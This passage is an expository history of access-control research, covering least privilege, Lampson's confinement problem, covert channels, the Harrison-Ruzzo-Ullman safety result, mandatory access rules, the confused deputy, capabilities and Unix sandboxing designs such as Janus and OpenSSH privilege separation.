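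Errors in a policy also tend to increase the excess. The user notices at once if G is too small, because the file doesn't print, but if G is too large, printing works and she has no reason to look for a mistake. Saltzer warned that a confused user who granted too much access might not find out until too late. The Multics team had tried some more flexible controls and abandoned them because accidental misuse could outweigh the benefits. Saltzer concluded that protection should become simpler and less general, which limits how finely users can divide permissions.

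### Tasks whose needs are unknown

To keep G equal to N, someone has to know N before the program runs. This is easy for printing, because the user names the file. Saltzer described several harder cases in Multics.

Multics had an administrator, whom Saltzer called the locksmith, who could restore access when something went wrong. If a manager with sole control of an important file was disabled in a car accident, the locksmith could let another manager use it. Nobody could predict which files would need his help, so Multics let him change access to every file. He could also give himself access to any of them, and the system kept no audit record. Saltzer's remedy was to make the locksmith work through a restricted program that recorded what he did.

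The access a task needs can also depend on the design of the rest of the system. Multics stored each user's disk usage figures in that user's directories, so the billing program had to be able to read every directory. The program needed all that access, so it had no excess privilege under this design. Saltzer still counted it as having too much privilege, because the designers could have put the figures in a separate accounts file. Applying least privilege therefore involves redesigning systems so that tasks need less access, as well as removing permissions they don't need.

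About 300 of the roughly 2,000 program modules in Multics were in the most protected area, where an error in any of them might compromise the whole system. At perhaps 200 lines each on average, they came to some 60,000 lines. Saltzer gave three reasons why so much code was there. Calls between rings had been expensive, the team had hurried to get the first version running, and in some cases nobody had analysed a complex subsystem carefully enough to separate the parts that needed protection. He thought a redesign might reduce the code by as much as a factor of ten, and a project to attempt this was under way.

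Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the eight principles "serve best as warnings", and treated none of them as an absolute rule. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and designers should review it to make sure that the trouble has been dealt with or is unimportant. This leaves a great deal to judgement. On this reading, a designer who examines the printing program's 1,999 excess permissions and decides that they don't matter has followed the advice.

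### Which principles lasted

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Richard Smith, a security consultant and textbook author, compared those principles with later practice. He reviewed 12 security textbooks from the previous ten years and found that almost all of them included least privilege, usually under that name. He also pointed to sudo on Unix and User Account Control on Windows. Both let a person use administrator permissions for one task instead of holding them all the time, which shortens the time that person has more privilege than needed.

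Smith judged that the principles of open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege (often called "segregation of duties") and least common mechanism were also thriving. Least common mechanism had survived largely because computers had become cheap. People who distrusted each other no longer had to share a machine, so they followed the principle "by default, not intention".

He thought designers had largely abandoned the other three. Companies sell new versions of software by adding features, which works against economy of mechanism. Designers often put cost ahead of psychological acceptability, and passwords remained common even though people found them hard to use properly. Complete mediation no longer suited networks in which firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each make part of a decision.

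Smith's case against complete mediation is weaker for a single computer. He noted that operating systems still generally check a user's permissions when a program opens a file, although they may ignore later changes to those permissions. His evidence for the success of least privilege is also limited, because a principle can appear in every textbook while most programs still run with far more permissions than they need.

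Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about two further ideas from physical security. The first, work factor, compares the effort needed to break a mechanism with the attacker's resources. They calculated that a computer making a million guesses per second could try all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords in less than half a second. But an attacker might instead find a programming error, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take. The second idea was to record break-ins that the system failed to prevent. They doubted its value because a clever intruder could erase the record. By 2012, according to Smith, most analysts and developers had accepted both ideas, and every secure system logged events for later auditing.

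## What access control cannot guarantee, 1973–1988

Suppose a system follows all of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. It checks every access, no program can bypass the checks, and each program has only the permissions it needs. A program can still pass on data it was allowed to read. A permission can spread from user to user in ways nobody foresaw when granting it, and a program can use a permission it needs for something nobody intended. Between 1973 and 1988, researchers worked out how much access control can do about each problem.

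### The confinement problem

In Lampson's example of the two competitors, U could keep V's program away from most of U's circuit designs, but had to give it the circuit that needed analysing. V's program might then send that circuit to V. Lampson examined this danger in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which one program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it data. The confinement problem is how to let the service use the data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone but the customer.

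The service might also not work as advertised. Lampson saw no general technical solution to this other than certifying the program. But a customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence when claiming compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, including one written to leak data. He did not promise that every program would still work under confinement, and one that tried to leak data might be trapped.

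He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* use anything the kernel stores that the service can change and another program can read. The service might write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the service finishes.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. The owner has to see the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill might reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
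- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. For example, the service can change the load on the machine, and another program can measure how the machine's performance changes.

Some storage channels are hard to spot. Lampson credited A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories with an example in which the service only needs permission to read files that its owner can write to. Many systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. While the service has a file open, the owner's program finds it locked. The two programs can therefore treat a locked file as a 1 and an unlocked file as a 0. With three files, called data, sendclock and receiveclock, they can transmit a stream of bits:

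1. The service locks or unlocks data to set the bit, and then locks sendclock to signal that the bit is ready.
2. The owner's program notices that sendclock is locked, tests data, records the bit and locks receiveclock to acknowledge it.
3. The service unlocks sendclock. The owner's program then unlocks receiveclock, and they can start on the next bit.

The kernel can close this channel by copying the file when someone tries to write to it while a confined program is reading it. The confined program continues with the copy and the write proceeds, so the writer never learns that anyone was reading. Lampson classed file locks as storage because the kernel maintains them, but usage later changed. According to Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, Richard Kemmerer counted a channel as covert if it used anything other than a data object, so his definition included file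 locks.

The channel through the system load is noisy, because other programs affect the load too. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however small the service's effect on performance is, provided it is not zero. Suppose the service tries to send ten bits per second and the receiver reads each one correctly only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely for a 0 and a 1, information theory gives the capacity of each attempt as

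1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029 bits.

Ten attempts per second therefore carry about 0.29 bits per second. At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key could in principle leak in a little over seven minutes.

### Lampson's rules

A confined program must not remember anything between calls, or it could save one customer's data and return it when the program's owner calls. For a program that meets this condition, Lampson's simplest rule is *total isolation*, which forbids it to call any other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because it also forbids calls to the kernel. Even a program that makes no explicit calls uses the kernel when its turn on the processor ends or when it needs a page of memory from the disk.

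The *transitivity* rule is less strict. It lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts the second program not to leak or if the system confines it too. The kernel cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. A trustworthy kernel must block every channel, and Lampson doubted that every channel could be found rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity. He assumed for the sake of argument that his list of examples was complete, so he showed only that confinement was plausible.

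For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the caller determines everything the service puts into them. The customer therefore writes her own bill, much as a company states the price in a purchase order, which the seller can refuse. If the service's owner publishes the rates, the customer or a trusted intermediary can work out the bill without help from the service.

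Masking a covert channel also requires *enforcement*, which means the kernel has to make the program's effect on the system match the customer's specification, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This wastes some of the machine's capacity. A less wasteful option is to accept some leakage but limit the channel's capacity. In the example above, slowing the channel from ten attempts per second to one per minute would increase the time to leak the key from seven minutes to about three days. That might protect a key that changes every day, but not one used for years.

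Steven Lipner took up the problem in 1975. As Crowell and colleagues summarise his argument, every process can get some information about time, so each would need a virtual clock driven only by its own activity. A calculation would then appear to take the same time whatever other programs were doing. This is hard to arrange when programs share a processor and disk. Such sharing later made processor side channels possible. Even with virtual clocks, a person at a terminal can always look at a real clock.

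Kemmerer later proposed a more systematic search for covert channels, using a table of every shared resource and every operation that can read or change it. Crowell and colleagues say this gives better assurance, but no guarantee, that the search has found every channel.

### Predicting where a permission can go

A user who lets a colleague read a file may want to know who else could gain that permission. Lampson's copy flag can stop a particular transfer, but other domains may hold the same permission with the flag set, which lets them pass it on. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could answer such questions for any set of rules.

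In their model, a protection system consists of a finite set of kinds of permission and a finite set of commands for changing the access matrix. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain permissions. If they do, the command carries out a fixed sequence of operations, each of which adds or removes a permission, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A subject is an active entity with a row in the matrix, such as a process. For example, one command might check that Sam owns a file and then add "read" to Joe's cell for that file.

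The safety question is whether a sequence of commands, run from a given starting matrix, can add a permission r to a cell that did not already contain it. If one can, the matrix is unsafe for r. Owners can usually give their permissions away, which would make nearly every matrix unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues suggested first removing from the matrix the owner and anyone else trusted not to pass the permission on.

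*The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2013) gives an example in which a single user, Alice, owns a file but does not have "read" permission for it. The only command that grants "read" requires the granter to have it already. Nobody has it, so nobody can ever get it, and the matrix is safe for "read". But the matrix is unsafe for "own", because Alice can create a new file and become its owner.

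Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every protection system. Their proof made the access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is over one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a fixed rule determines the new symbol, the new state and whether the head moves left or right, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

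The construction uses one subject for each tape cell. Each subject "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's permissions for itself include one that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell under the head also has a permission for itself that represents the machine's state. The matrix below represents a tape containing W, X, Y and Z, with the machine in state q and its head over the second cell. "End" marks the last cell so far.

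| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose a machine in state q with its head over an X must replace the X with a Y, enter state p and move left. The corresponding command checks that one subject owns another and that the second has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces the second subject's q and X with Y and gives the first subject the right p over itself. In the table, s₂'s cell for itself becomes "Y" and s₁'s cell for itself becomes "W, p". If the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

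At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The permission that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question would therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that safety can be undecidable even for a single, fixed protection system, because one universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. But they stressed that the theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe, or finding an algorithm that decides safety for a restricted class of systems. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro complained that the theorem is often taken to mean that safety is never decidable. They read it as showing that it is "depressingly easy" to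 design rules whose safety is undecidable.

### Rules that permit a prediction

One decidable class consists of systems in which each command performs a single operation. Commands can tell objects apart only by the permissions in each object's row and column. In these systems, no command can both create an object and mark it with a permission, so a program cannot build the long chain of distinguishable subjects that the Turing machine needs. The restriction is too severe for practical use, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

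Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the 1976 proof of this result. Harrison and colleagues assumed they could ignore commands that delete permissions. But under their definition, adding a permission back to a cell after deleting it counts as a leak, so deleting a permission can make a leak possible. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and the result still holds.

Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because there are then only finitely many possible matrices. Even with only 10 subjects, 100 objects and three kinds of permission, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices, because each of 3,000 permissions may be present or absent. Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding safety in this case is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and such problems probably take exponential time. A real machine has finite storage,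 so its safety is decidable in principle, but the computation may take too long to be useful.

Safety remains undecidable even when commands can only add to the access matrix. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* cite a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo for this result.

In 1976, the same year as the general theorem, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more useful protection system. An algorithm can decide its safety in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. The model, called take-grant, represents programs and files as points in a graph and permissions as labelled arrows between them. If program A has "take" permission for program B, A can copy any permission that B holds. If A has "grant" permission for B, A can give B any permission that A holds. Two other rules create new points and remove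 permissions.

Suppose every point except one file is an active program. A program that cannot read the file can obtain permission only if a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects it to a program that already has permission. The directions of the arrows do not matter, because two cooperating programs can get around an arrow that points the wrong way by creating a new point that both can use. An algorithm therefore only has to search the graph for a chain. If the chain includes passive objects, the test is more complicated but still fast. This test is possible because the four rules are fixed, whereas Harrison and colleagues let the designer write any commands.

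The algorithm assumes that every program along the chain will pass the permission on. If it finds no chain, the permission cannot spread, but finding one shows only that it might. Miller and Shapiro describe this kind of analysis as giving a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

### Borrowed programs and mandatory rules

Even a reliable "no" rules out only the permission itself. As with Lampson's copy flag, a user who can read a file can still send its contents to someone who cannot, and a program she runs can do so without her knowledge.

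Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire. It normally runs with all of the user's permissions, so it could search her email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. A program that appears useful but secretly abuses the permissions of whoever runs it is called a Trojan horse.

Running the game in its own domain with very few permissions would solve this problem. Such a domain helps less when a borrowed program needs private data to do its job, as a spelling checker for letters does. If the checker can also write to a public file, it can copy the letters there.

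Saltzer and Schroeder called access control *discretionary* when the creator of a file can decide who else may use it. A Trojan horse can exploit that freedom, because the system cannot distinguish permission changes the user makes from those made by a program acting for her. *Mandatory* access control adds rules that neither the user nor her programs can change.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula described the best-known mandatory rules in 1973, for computers that held classified information. Each object has a classification and each process has a clearance, both on a scale such as confidential, secret and top secret. A process may read only objects at or below its own level (the simple security property) and may write only to objects at or above that level (the *-property, pronounced "star property").

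The second rule stops the spelling checker. In this example, the system has only two labels, public and private. The user has permission to read and write both the letters and a notice on a public website. The table shows what the mandatory rules still allow her programs to do.

| | Letters (private) | Notice (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Process labelled private | read, write | read |
| Process labelled public | write | read, write |

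To check the private letters, the spelling checker has to run as a private process. If it then tries to copy a letter into the public notice, the system blocks it, even though the user herself may write to the notice. If the checker runs as a public process instead, it can change the notice but cannot read the letters. The checker can also create a new file, but the same rules apply to that file's label.

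Dorothy Denning's work of 1976 treated such rules as a general theory of information flow. The system gives every piece of data a label and computes a label for anything derived from it. With two labels, let L(x) be 0 if x is public and 1 if it is private. If a program calculates c from a and b, then

L(c) = max(L(a), L(b)),

and data may move from x to y only if L(x) ≤ L(y). A total calculated from a public price list and a private order is therefore private. Denning also allowed labels that do not form a single scale. For example, a medical record and a payroll record might have labels that are equally restrictive but different, and a file that combines the two then needs a label at least as restrictive as both.

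A program can reveal private information without copying it. If a program writes "yes" to a public file only when a private answer is yes, anyone who reads the public file learns the private answer. A system that tracks individual variables must therefore also track which private data determined whether an instruction ran.

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. In the table, the public process may write to the private letters, so it could fill them with nonsense. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed reversing the directions for labels that record how trustworthy data is. A trusted process may not read untrusted data, and an untrusted process may not write to trusted data. (Researchers have since tried related rules against prompt injection.)

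Labels tend to become more restrictive over time, because anything derived from private data is also labeled private. If a hospital calculates the average length of a patient's stay from private records, the average gets a private label too. Before the hospital can publish it, someone with permission must change the label to public, and the rules cannot determine whether a given average reveals too much. Any program with that permission is part of the trusted computing base.

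The rules also apply only to the flows that the system recognises. A private process that cannot write to a public file might still signal to a public process by locking files or changing the load on the machine. According to Crowell and colleagues, Lipner noted in 1975 that covert channels can arise unless the model captures every flow of information.

### The compiler and the billing file

A program can also misuse its permissions even when its code is not malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he described as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

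Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, where it recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT. Users did not have permission to write to STAT, so the company gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also contained BILL, which held the company's billing information.

A user running the compiler could type the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of BILL, the file that held billing information. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler's license allowed it. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

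The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could block output to SYSX, but its programmers had written the code before the directory had that name, and some users had good reasons to put output there. It could block output only to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the company added another. Hardy pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the license.

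Least privilege would have reduced the damage but not removed the fault. If the compiler had been allowed to write to STAT and no other file in SYSX, it could not have destroyed BILL. But a user could still have named STAT as the file for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Least privilege could not have prevented this, because the compiler needed permission to write to STAT to do its job.

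According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had permissions from two sources and could not specify which to use when opening a file. It should have used the license for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the system allowed access if either source permitted it. Hardy therefore called the compiler a confused deputy.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permissions and the user's. This would have protected BILL, because a request to open it with the user's permissions would have failed. But some programs needed more than two sets of permissions, and the call did not cover permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained 14 uses of "and" or "or".

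### Ambient authority

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) named the general condition behind this fault *ambient authority*. A program has ambient authority when its permissions apply automatically to whatever it does, without the program specifying which it means to use. They compared this to doors that have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. Their example is Unix, where a program asks to open a file by name and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

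Under a capability system, Hardy's compiler would work differently:

1. The company gives the compiler a capability to write to STAT when it installs the compiler.
2. The user passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. She cannot pass one for BILL or STAT, because she does not have one.
3. The compiler writes the statistics using the first capability and the debugging output using the second.

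A file name identifies an object but gives no permission to use it, so the compiler has to find the permission somewhere else. A capability both identifies the object and gives permission to use it, so the user can only choose an output file she is allowed to write to, and the compiler does not have to check any names.

Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. When a user types "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the command interpreter passes the two names to the program cp, which opens the files itself. Since she might type any two names, cp needs access to every file she can use. When she types "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command interpreter opens both files before the program cat starts, and gives it two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to the open files. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that cat needs no other access to do this job, although Unix still runs it with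 all the user's permissions.

Capabilities make it easier to avoid confused deputies, but a programmer can still create one. Miller and colleagues considered a program that holds many capabilities and tries each of them until one works. Such a program might use its own capability to do something for a user who isn't authorized to do it. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for.

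### Revocation

One objection to capabilities was that nobody could take them back, because the person who gives a capability cannot remove it from the recipient's list. Miller and colleagues answered with a method that David Redell had described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a file for a week. She creates a small program, called a forwarder, that passes requests on to the file, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder instead of the file. She keeps a second capability that can switch the forwarder off. When she does so, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer works, and neither do any copies he has given to other people.

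The forwarder answers the claim that revocation is impossible, but it adds a step to every request, which can slow the system down, and Alice must set it up before she gives Bob access. Forwarders also make a system harder to audit. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted a security officer investigating an incident to be able to list everyone with access to an object. A list of those with capabilities for Alice's file would show the forwarder but not Bob. Miller and Shapiro acknowledged this and concluded that an auditor has to consider what programs like the forwarder do, as well as who holds which capabilities. That is reasonable for a short forwarder but much harder for a large intermediary program.

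### Boebert's argument

In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified capability system could not enforce the *-property. Miller and colleagues restate his attack with a low-level program, Alice, a high-level program, Bob, and one area of memory at each level. Alice can read and write the low memory, and Bob can read it but not write to it. The attack takes three steps:

1. Alice stores her capability to write to the low memory in the low memory itself.
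2. Bob reads the low memory, as the rules allow, and obtains the capability.
3. Bob reads secret data from the high memory and uses the capability to write it to the low memory, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues replied that the attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Most capability systems keep the two apart and require separate permissions for reading data and reading capabilities. If the system lets only data pass between levels, Bob can read Alice's data but cannot obtain her capability.

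Boebert's result still holds for a system that cannot distinguish capabilities from data. In some systems, a capability is a long secret number, like a password, so any program that can send a number can send a capability. Miller and colleagues note that some systems of this kind avoid the problem. They also cite a formal proof, published by Shapiro and Samuel Weber in 2000, that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the *-property. Miller and Shapiro quote Boebert as later calling his paper "no more than an offhand remark".

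The same separation lets a capability system address part of Lampson's confinement problem. The owner of a service supplies only its code, and the customer starts the program and provides every capability it will have. Miller and Shapiro compared this to buying a calculator in a box and seeing that no wires come out of it. If the customer gives the program no capability for the network or for any file that the service's owner can read, the program cannot send the customer's data out through them. KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped to build, confined programs in this way. But Miller and Shapiro explicitly left out covert channels, and the program might still signal to its owner by changing the load on the machine.

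### Are capabilities and access control lists equivalent?

Miller and colleagues also disputed the common view that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent because both store the same matrix, one by row and the other by column. They argued that this view ignores how a system's permissions change. A new process in a capability system can start with its own short list of capabilities. To give each process separate permissions through access control lists, the system would have to add the process's name to the list of every object it may use, then remove the name when the process ends. Access control lists therefore usually name users rather than programs, which is the drawback Lampson had seen in CTSS.

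This claim is stronger as a description of how people have used access control lists than of what the lists could do. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Lampson's access keys, for example, would let a list distinguish between programs. But they argue that no access control list can combine naming an object with permission to use it, because the list is stored with the object and a program needs some other way to name the object.

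The USENIX Security conference rejected their paper in 2003, according to a message Mark Miller posted as MarkM. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter called the paper a nice piece of work but complained that it compared improved capability systems with ordinary access control lists. VMS, an operating system from Digital Equipment Corporation, could combine an object's list with others, including one for the running program, so that different programs could get different access. Leichter also thought the paper chose examples that favoured capabilities.

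Frantz (2015) replied, in a message with the same title, that *Capability Myths Demolished* described capability systems as people had built them since the 1970s, with no extensions. The reply defends the paper's use of the word "capability" but does not show that access control lists could not be extended too. The comparison between capabilities and access control lists also depends on how much of an existing system designers are willing to replace. Hardy warned that in some systems that added capabilities to their traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages had outweighed the combined advantages. He thought capabilities had to be the foundation of the whole system, which in practice meant building a new operating system.

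## Sandboxes and divided programs on Unix, 1979–2007

Most programmers in the 1980s and 1990s had to secure software on existing operating systems. On servers and workstations, that often meant Unix, which decides what a process may do mainly based on which user it runs as.

### Users, root and setuid programs

Unix gives each process a user ID (UID), the number of the account it runs for. When the process opens a file, the kernel compares the UID and the user's groups with the file's permissions. A program normally gets the UID of the user who starts it. A user cannot set up a weaker account for a photo tool herself, because that requires the administrator's account, called root or the superuser.

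The kernel skips nearly all of its permission checks for root. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, pointed out that apart from access to files, the kernel "differentiates mainly between the superuser and everyone else". A mail server traditionally needs root to accept connections on the standard mail port, but the same privilege lets it read every file on the machine and stop any process.

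Ordinary users sometimes need root's power too. A user has to be able to change her own password, but if she could write to the password file, she could change everyone else's. Unix solves this with setuid programs. When a program's file is marked setuid, the kernel runs the program with the UID of the file's owner, whoever starts it. The passwd program is setuid and belongs to root, so it runs as root, and only its own code limits the change to the caller's entry. It needs to update one file but has permission to do almost anything. Because the caller chooses a setuid program's input, it can easily become a confused deputy. An attacker who finds a memory error in one that runs as root may gain root's power.

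Large programs that ran as root repeatedly caused security problems. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) recalled warning in 1995 about Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. He had said that its design turned any minor bug in its 41,000 lines into a major security risk. He counted 14 announcements of security holes in Sendmail over the next two years.

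### What chroot restricts

The chroot system call, which dates from 1979, changes the directory where a process's file paths begin. After a process calls chroot on /var/empty, the path /etc/passwd means /var/empty/etc/passwd, which does not exist. The process can no longer name any file outside the chosen directory.

A process confined by chroot can still use files it opened earlier. Provos and colleagues noted that it can also make network connections, collect information such as the system time, and slow the machine down by starting processes or long computations. If it still runs as root, it can escape, for example by creating a device file that gives direct access to the disk. A program therefore has to give up root after calling chroot.

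Only root may call chroot, because otherwise a user could put a false password file in a directory of her own and run a setuid program there that trusted it. A user who wants to confine a photo tool with chroot therefore first needs complete power over the machine.

### Checking memory accesses

Three designs of the 1990s restricted programs without chroot, each with its check in a different place. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues put the check in the program's own instructions (*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, 1993).

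Researchers wanted to protect a large program from small pieces of code that other people had written for it. Users of the POSTGRES database, for example, could add code for new types of data, such as polygons. That code ran inside the database's process, so a bug in it could corrupt the database. Running the added code in a separate process would have prevented this, but calls between processes were slow. On a DECstation workstation, an ordinary procedure call took 0.1 microseconds, while a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds.

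In software fault isolation, the added module shares the database's process but has its own segments of memory, one for code and one for data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same digits. The compiler inserts two instructions before any write whose address it cannot determine in advance. Suppose addresses in the module's data segment begin with the hexadecimal digits 12, and the module tries to write to 34005678. The first inserted instruction clears the leading digits, which gives 00005678. The second sets them to 12, so the write goes to 12005678, inside the module's own segment. Such a write can damage the module's data but not the database's.

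A malicious module could jump past the two inserted instructions, straight to the write, so the write takes its address from a register that the rest of the module never uses. After such a jump, that register still holds an address inside the segment from its last use. The compiler treats jumps in the same way, and the module can leave its code segment only through a table of approved entry points. A separate program checks the compiled code before it runs, so a compiler mistake need not lead to a breach. The module must also make its system calls through trusted code, since it could otherwise close files that the database was using.

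These changes slowed a set of test programs by an average of 4.3%, and a call into the module took about 1.1 microseconds. In one database query with 1.4 million such calls, isolation added 5.7% to the running time. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 31.9%.

The 4.3% overhead covers only checks on writes and jumps. These protect the accuracy of the database but not its secrecy, because a module can still read anything in the process, including other users' records. Checking reads as well raised the average overhead to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on a DEC Alpha.

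### Checking system calls

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) dealt with whole programs. Web browsers passed downloaded documents and films to separate viewers, such as Ghostscript for PostScript files. PostScript is itself a programming language, and Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of code. Older versions of Ghostscript had let a malicious document read and write the user's files. Goldberg and colleagues ruled out chroot because it requires root and they wanted users to be able to protect themselves.

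Their system, Janus, runs the viewer under a second process that watches it. Solaris, a version of Unix, already let one process trace another's system calls for debugging, and Janus uses this facility as a filter:

1. The viewer makes a system call, for example to open the user's mail.
2. Solaris suspends the viewer and wakes Janus.
3. Janus compares the call and its arguments with a policy, which might allow the viewer to use its own temporary directory and read the system's shared libraries.
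4. If no rule allows the call, Janus makes it fail. Otherwise the viewer continues.

Janus also traces any process that the viewer starts. It allows a network connection only to the user's display, through an intermediary that keeps the viewer from interfering with other windows. Viewers needed no changes to run under Janus. Some programs retry a denied call, so Janus kills a program after denying 100 identical calls in a row.

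Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, which made it much easier to inspect than the programs it confined. Brewer (1998), one of Janus's designers, summarised the approach in the lecture notes *Secure Environment Java Security* as "guard only the entrances and exits". Applications will have bugs, so the code that enforces security should be separate from them.

Goldberg and colleagues timed Janus on seven PostScript documents and nine films, running each file 50 times with Janus and 50 times without it. They found no significant slowdown. Janus checks permissions when a program opens a file, and later reads and writes run at full speed. Viewers also spend much of their time computing, which involves no system calls. The result may therefore not hold for a program that constantly opens files.

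The design's weakness is that the filter and the kernel may interpret the same call differently. Garfinkel warned in *Traps and Pitfalls* that mistakes in building such a filter can make it easy to circumvent. For example, a symbolic link is a file that redirects a program to another path, so a file name that appears to be inside the sandbox may lead to the user's mail. Even if the filter follows the link first, another process might change it before the kernel opens the file.

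Goldberg and colleagues called their approach "sandboxing" and credited the term to Wahbe and colleagues, who had used it only for the two instructions they inserted.

### Checking inside the language runtime

Java put the check in the software that runs the program. A web page could supply an applet, a small Java program that the browser ran on the user's machine. Java's compiler had translated the applet into bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine, and the browser's Java runtime carried them out. The language gives a program no way to make up a memory address, and the runtime checks that the bytecode follows the language's rules.

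An applet therefore has to call Java's libraries to open a file or a network connection. The library first checks the request with a component called the security manager. In the original scheme, the security manager gave programs already on the machine full access to files and downloaded applets very little. An applet that tried to open the mail folder would get an error.

According to Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, browsers enforced memory safety in software for portability and performance. The sandbox's overhead is hard to separate from that of Java itself, because many of the checks are part of the language.

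Those checks involve a lot of code, and the trusted computing base includes the bytecode checker, the runtime, the libraries and parts of the browser. In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach found many flaws in two browsers. Some were programming errors, but others came from unexpected interactions between browser features, or from differences between the rules of Java and those of its bytecode. A later version, *Java Security* (1997), also covered Microsoft's Internet Explorer and identified weaknesses in the design of the language and the bytecode format as another cause.

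In March 1996, according to *Securing Java*, David Hopwood of Oxford University found a flaw that made Java treat an attacker's applet as trusted code. The attacker could then take over the whole system. Goldberg and colleagues suggested running Java inside Janus as a second line of defence.

### Dividing the OpenSSH server

A sandbox limits a program from outside, which works well for a viewer that needs few permissions but badly for a login server. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection, and OpenSSH is a free implementation of it. The OpenSSH server has to read messages from strangers, but it also needs root to use the machine's private key, check passwords and start a session as the user who logs in. In earlier versions, one process did all of this for each connection, so a flaw in the code that read the messages could give root to someone without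 an account.

A filter like Janus cannot detect whether a login has succeeded, because only the server's internal state records that. The filter would have to allow everything the server might do for any user, and an attacker who took over the server could do the same things. Provos and colleagues therefore divided the server.

In their design, each connection has two processes. The *monitor* keeps root privileges and leaves all network communication to the *child*, which has no special permissions. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused UID, and chroot confines it to an empty directory where it cannot create files. When the child needs an operation that requires root, it sends the monitor a request over a private channel.

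The monitor has one short table of requests it accepts before login and another for afterwards. It also tracks the login's progress and exits if it receives a request that doesn't belong to the current stage. Provos and colleagues designed the requests to keep secrets out of the child, which can request a digital signature but never the private key.

Suppose that Alice logs in with a password:

1. Her computer connects to the server. The server starts a monitor, which starts a child, and the child gives up its permissions.
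2. Alice's computer and the child begin to agree on an encryption key. The child cannot open the file of suitable numbers for this calculation, so it asks the monitor to choose some. It may ask only once.
3. The child asks the monitor to sign a summary of the exchange with the machine's private key. Alice's computer checks the signature to make sure that it has reached the right server. Everything after this is encrypted.
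4. Alice's computer sends her user name. The child asks the monitor whether that user may log in, and the monitor remembers the name.
5. Alice's computer sends her password, and the child passes it to the monitor. The monitor checks it against the password database and records that the login succeeded.
6. The child hands over the state of the connection, including the encryption keys and any unread data, and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to Alice's UID and carries on from there.
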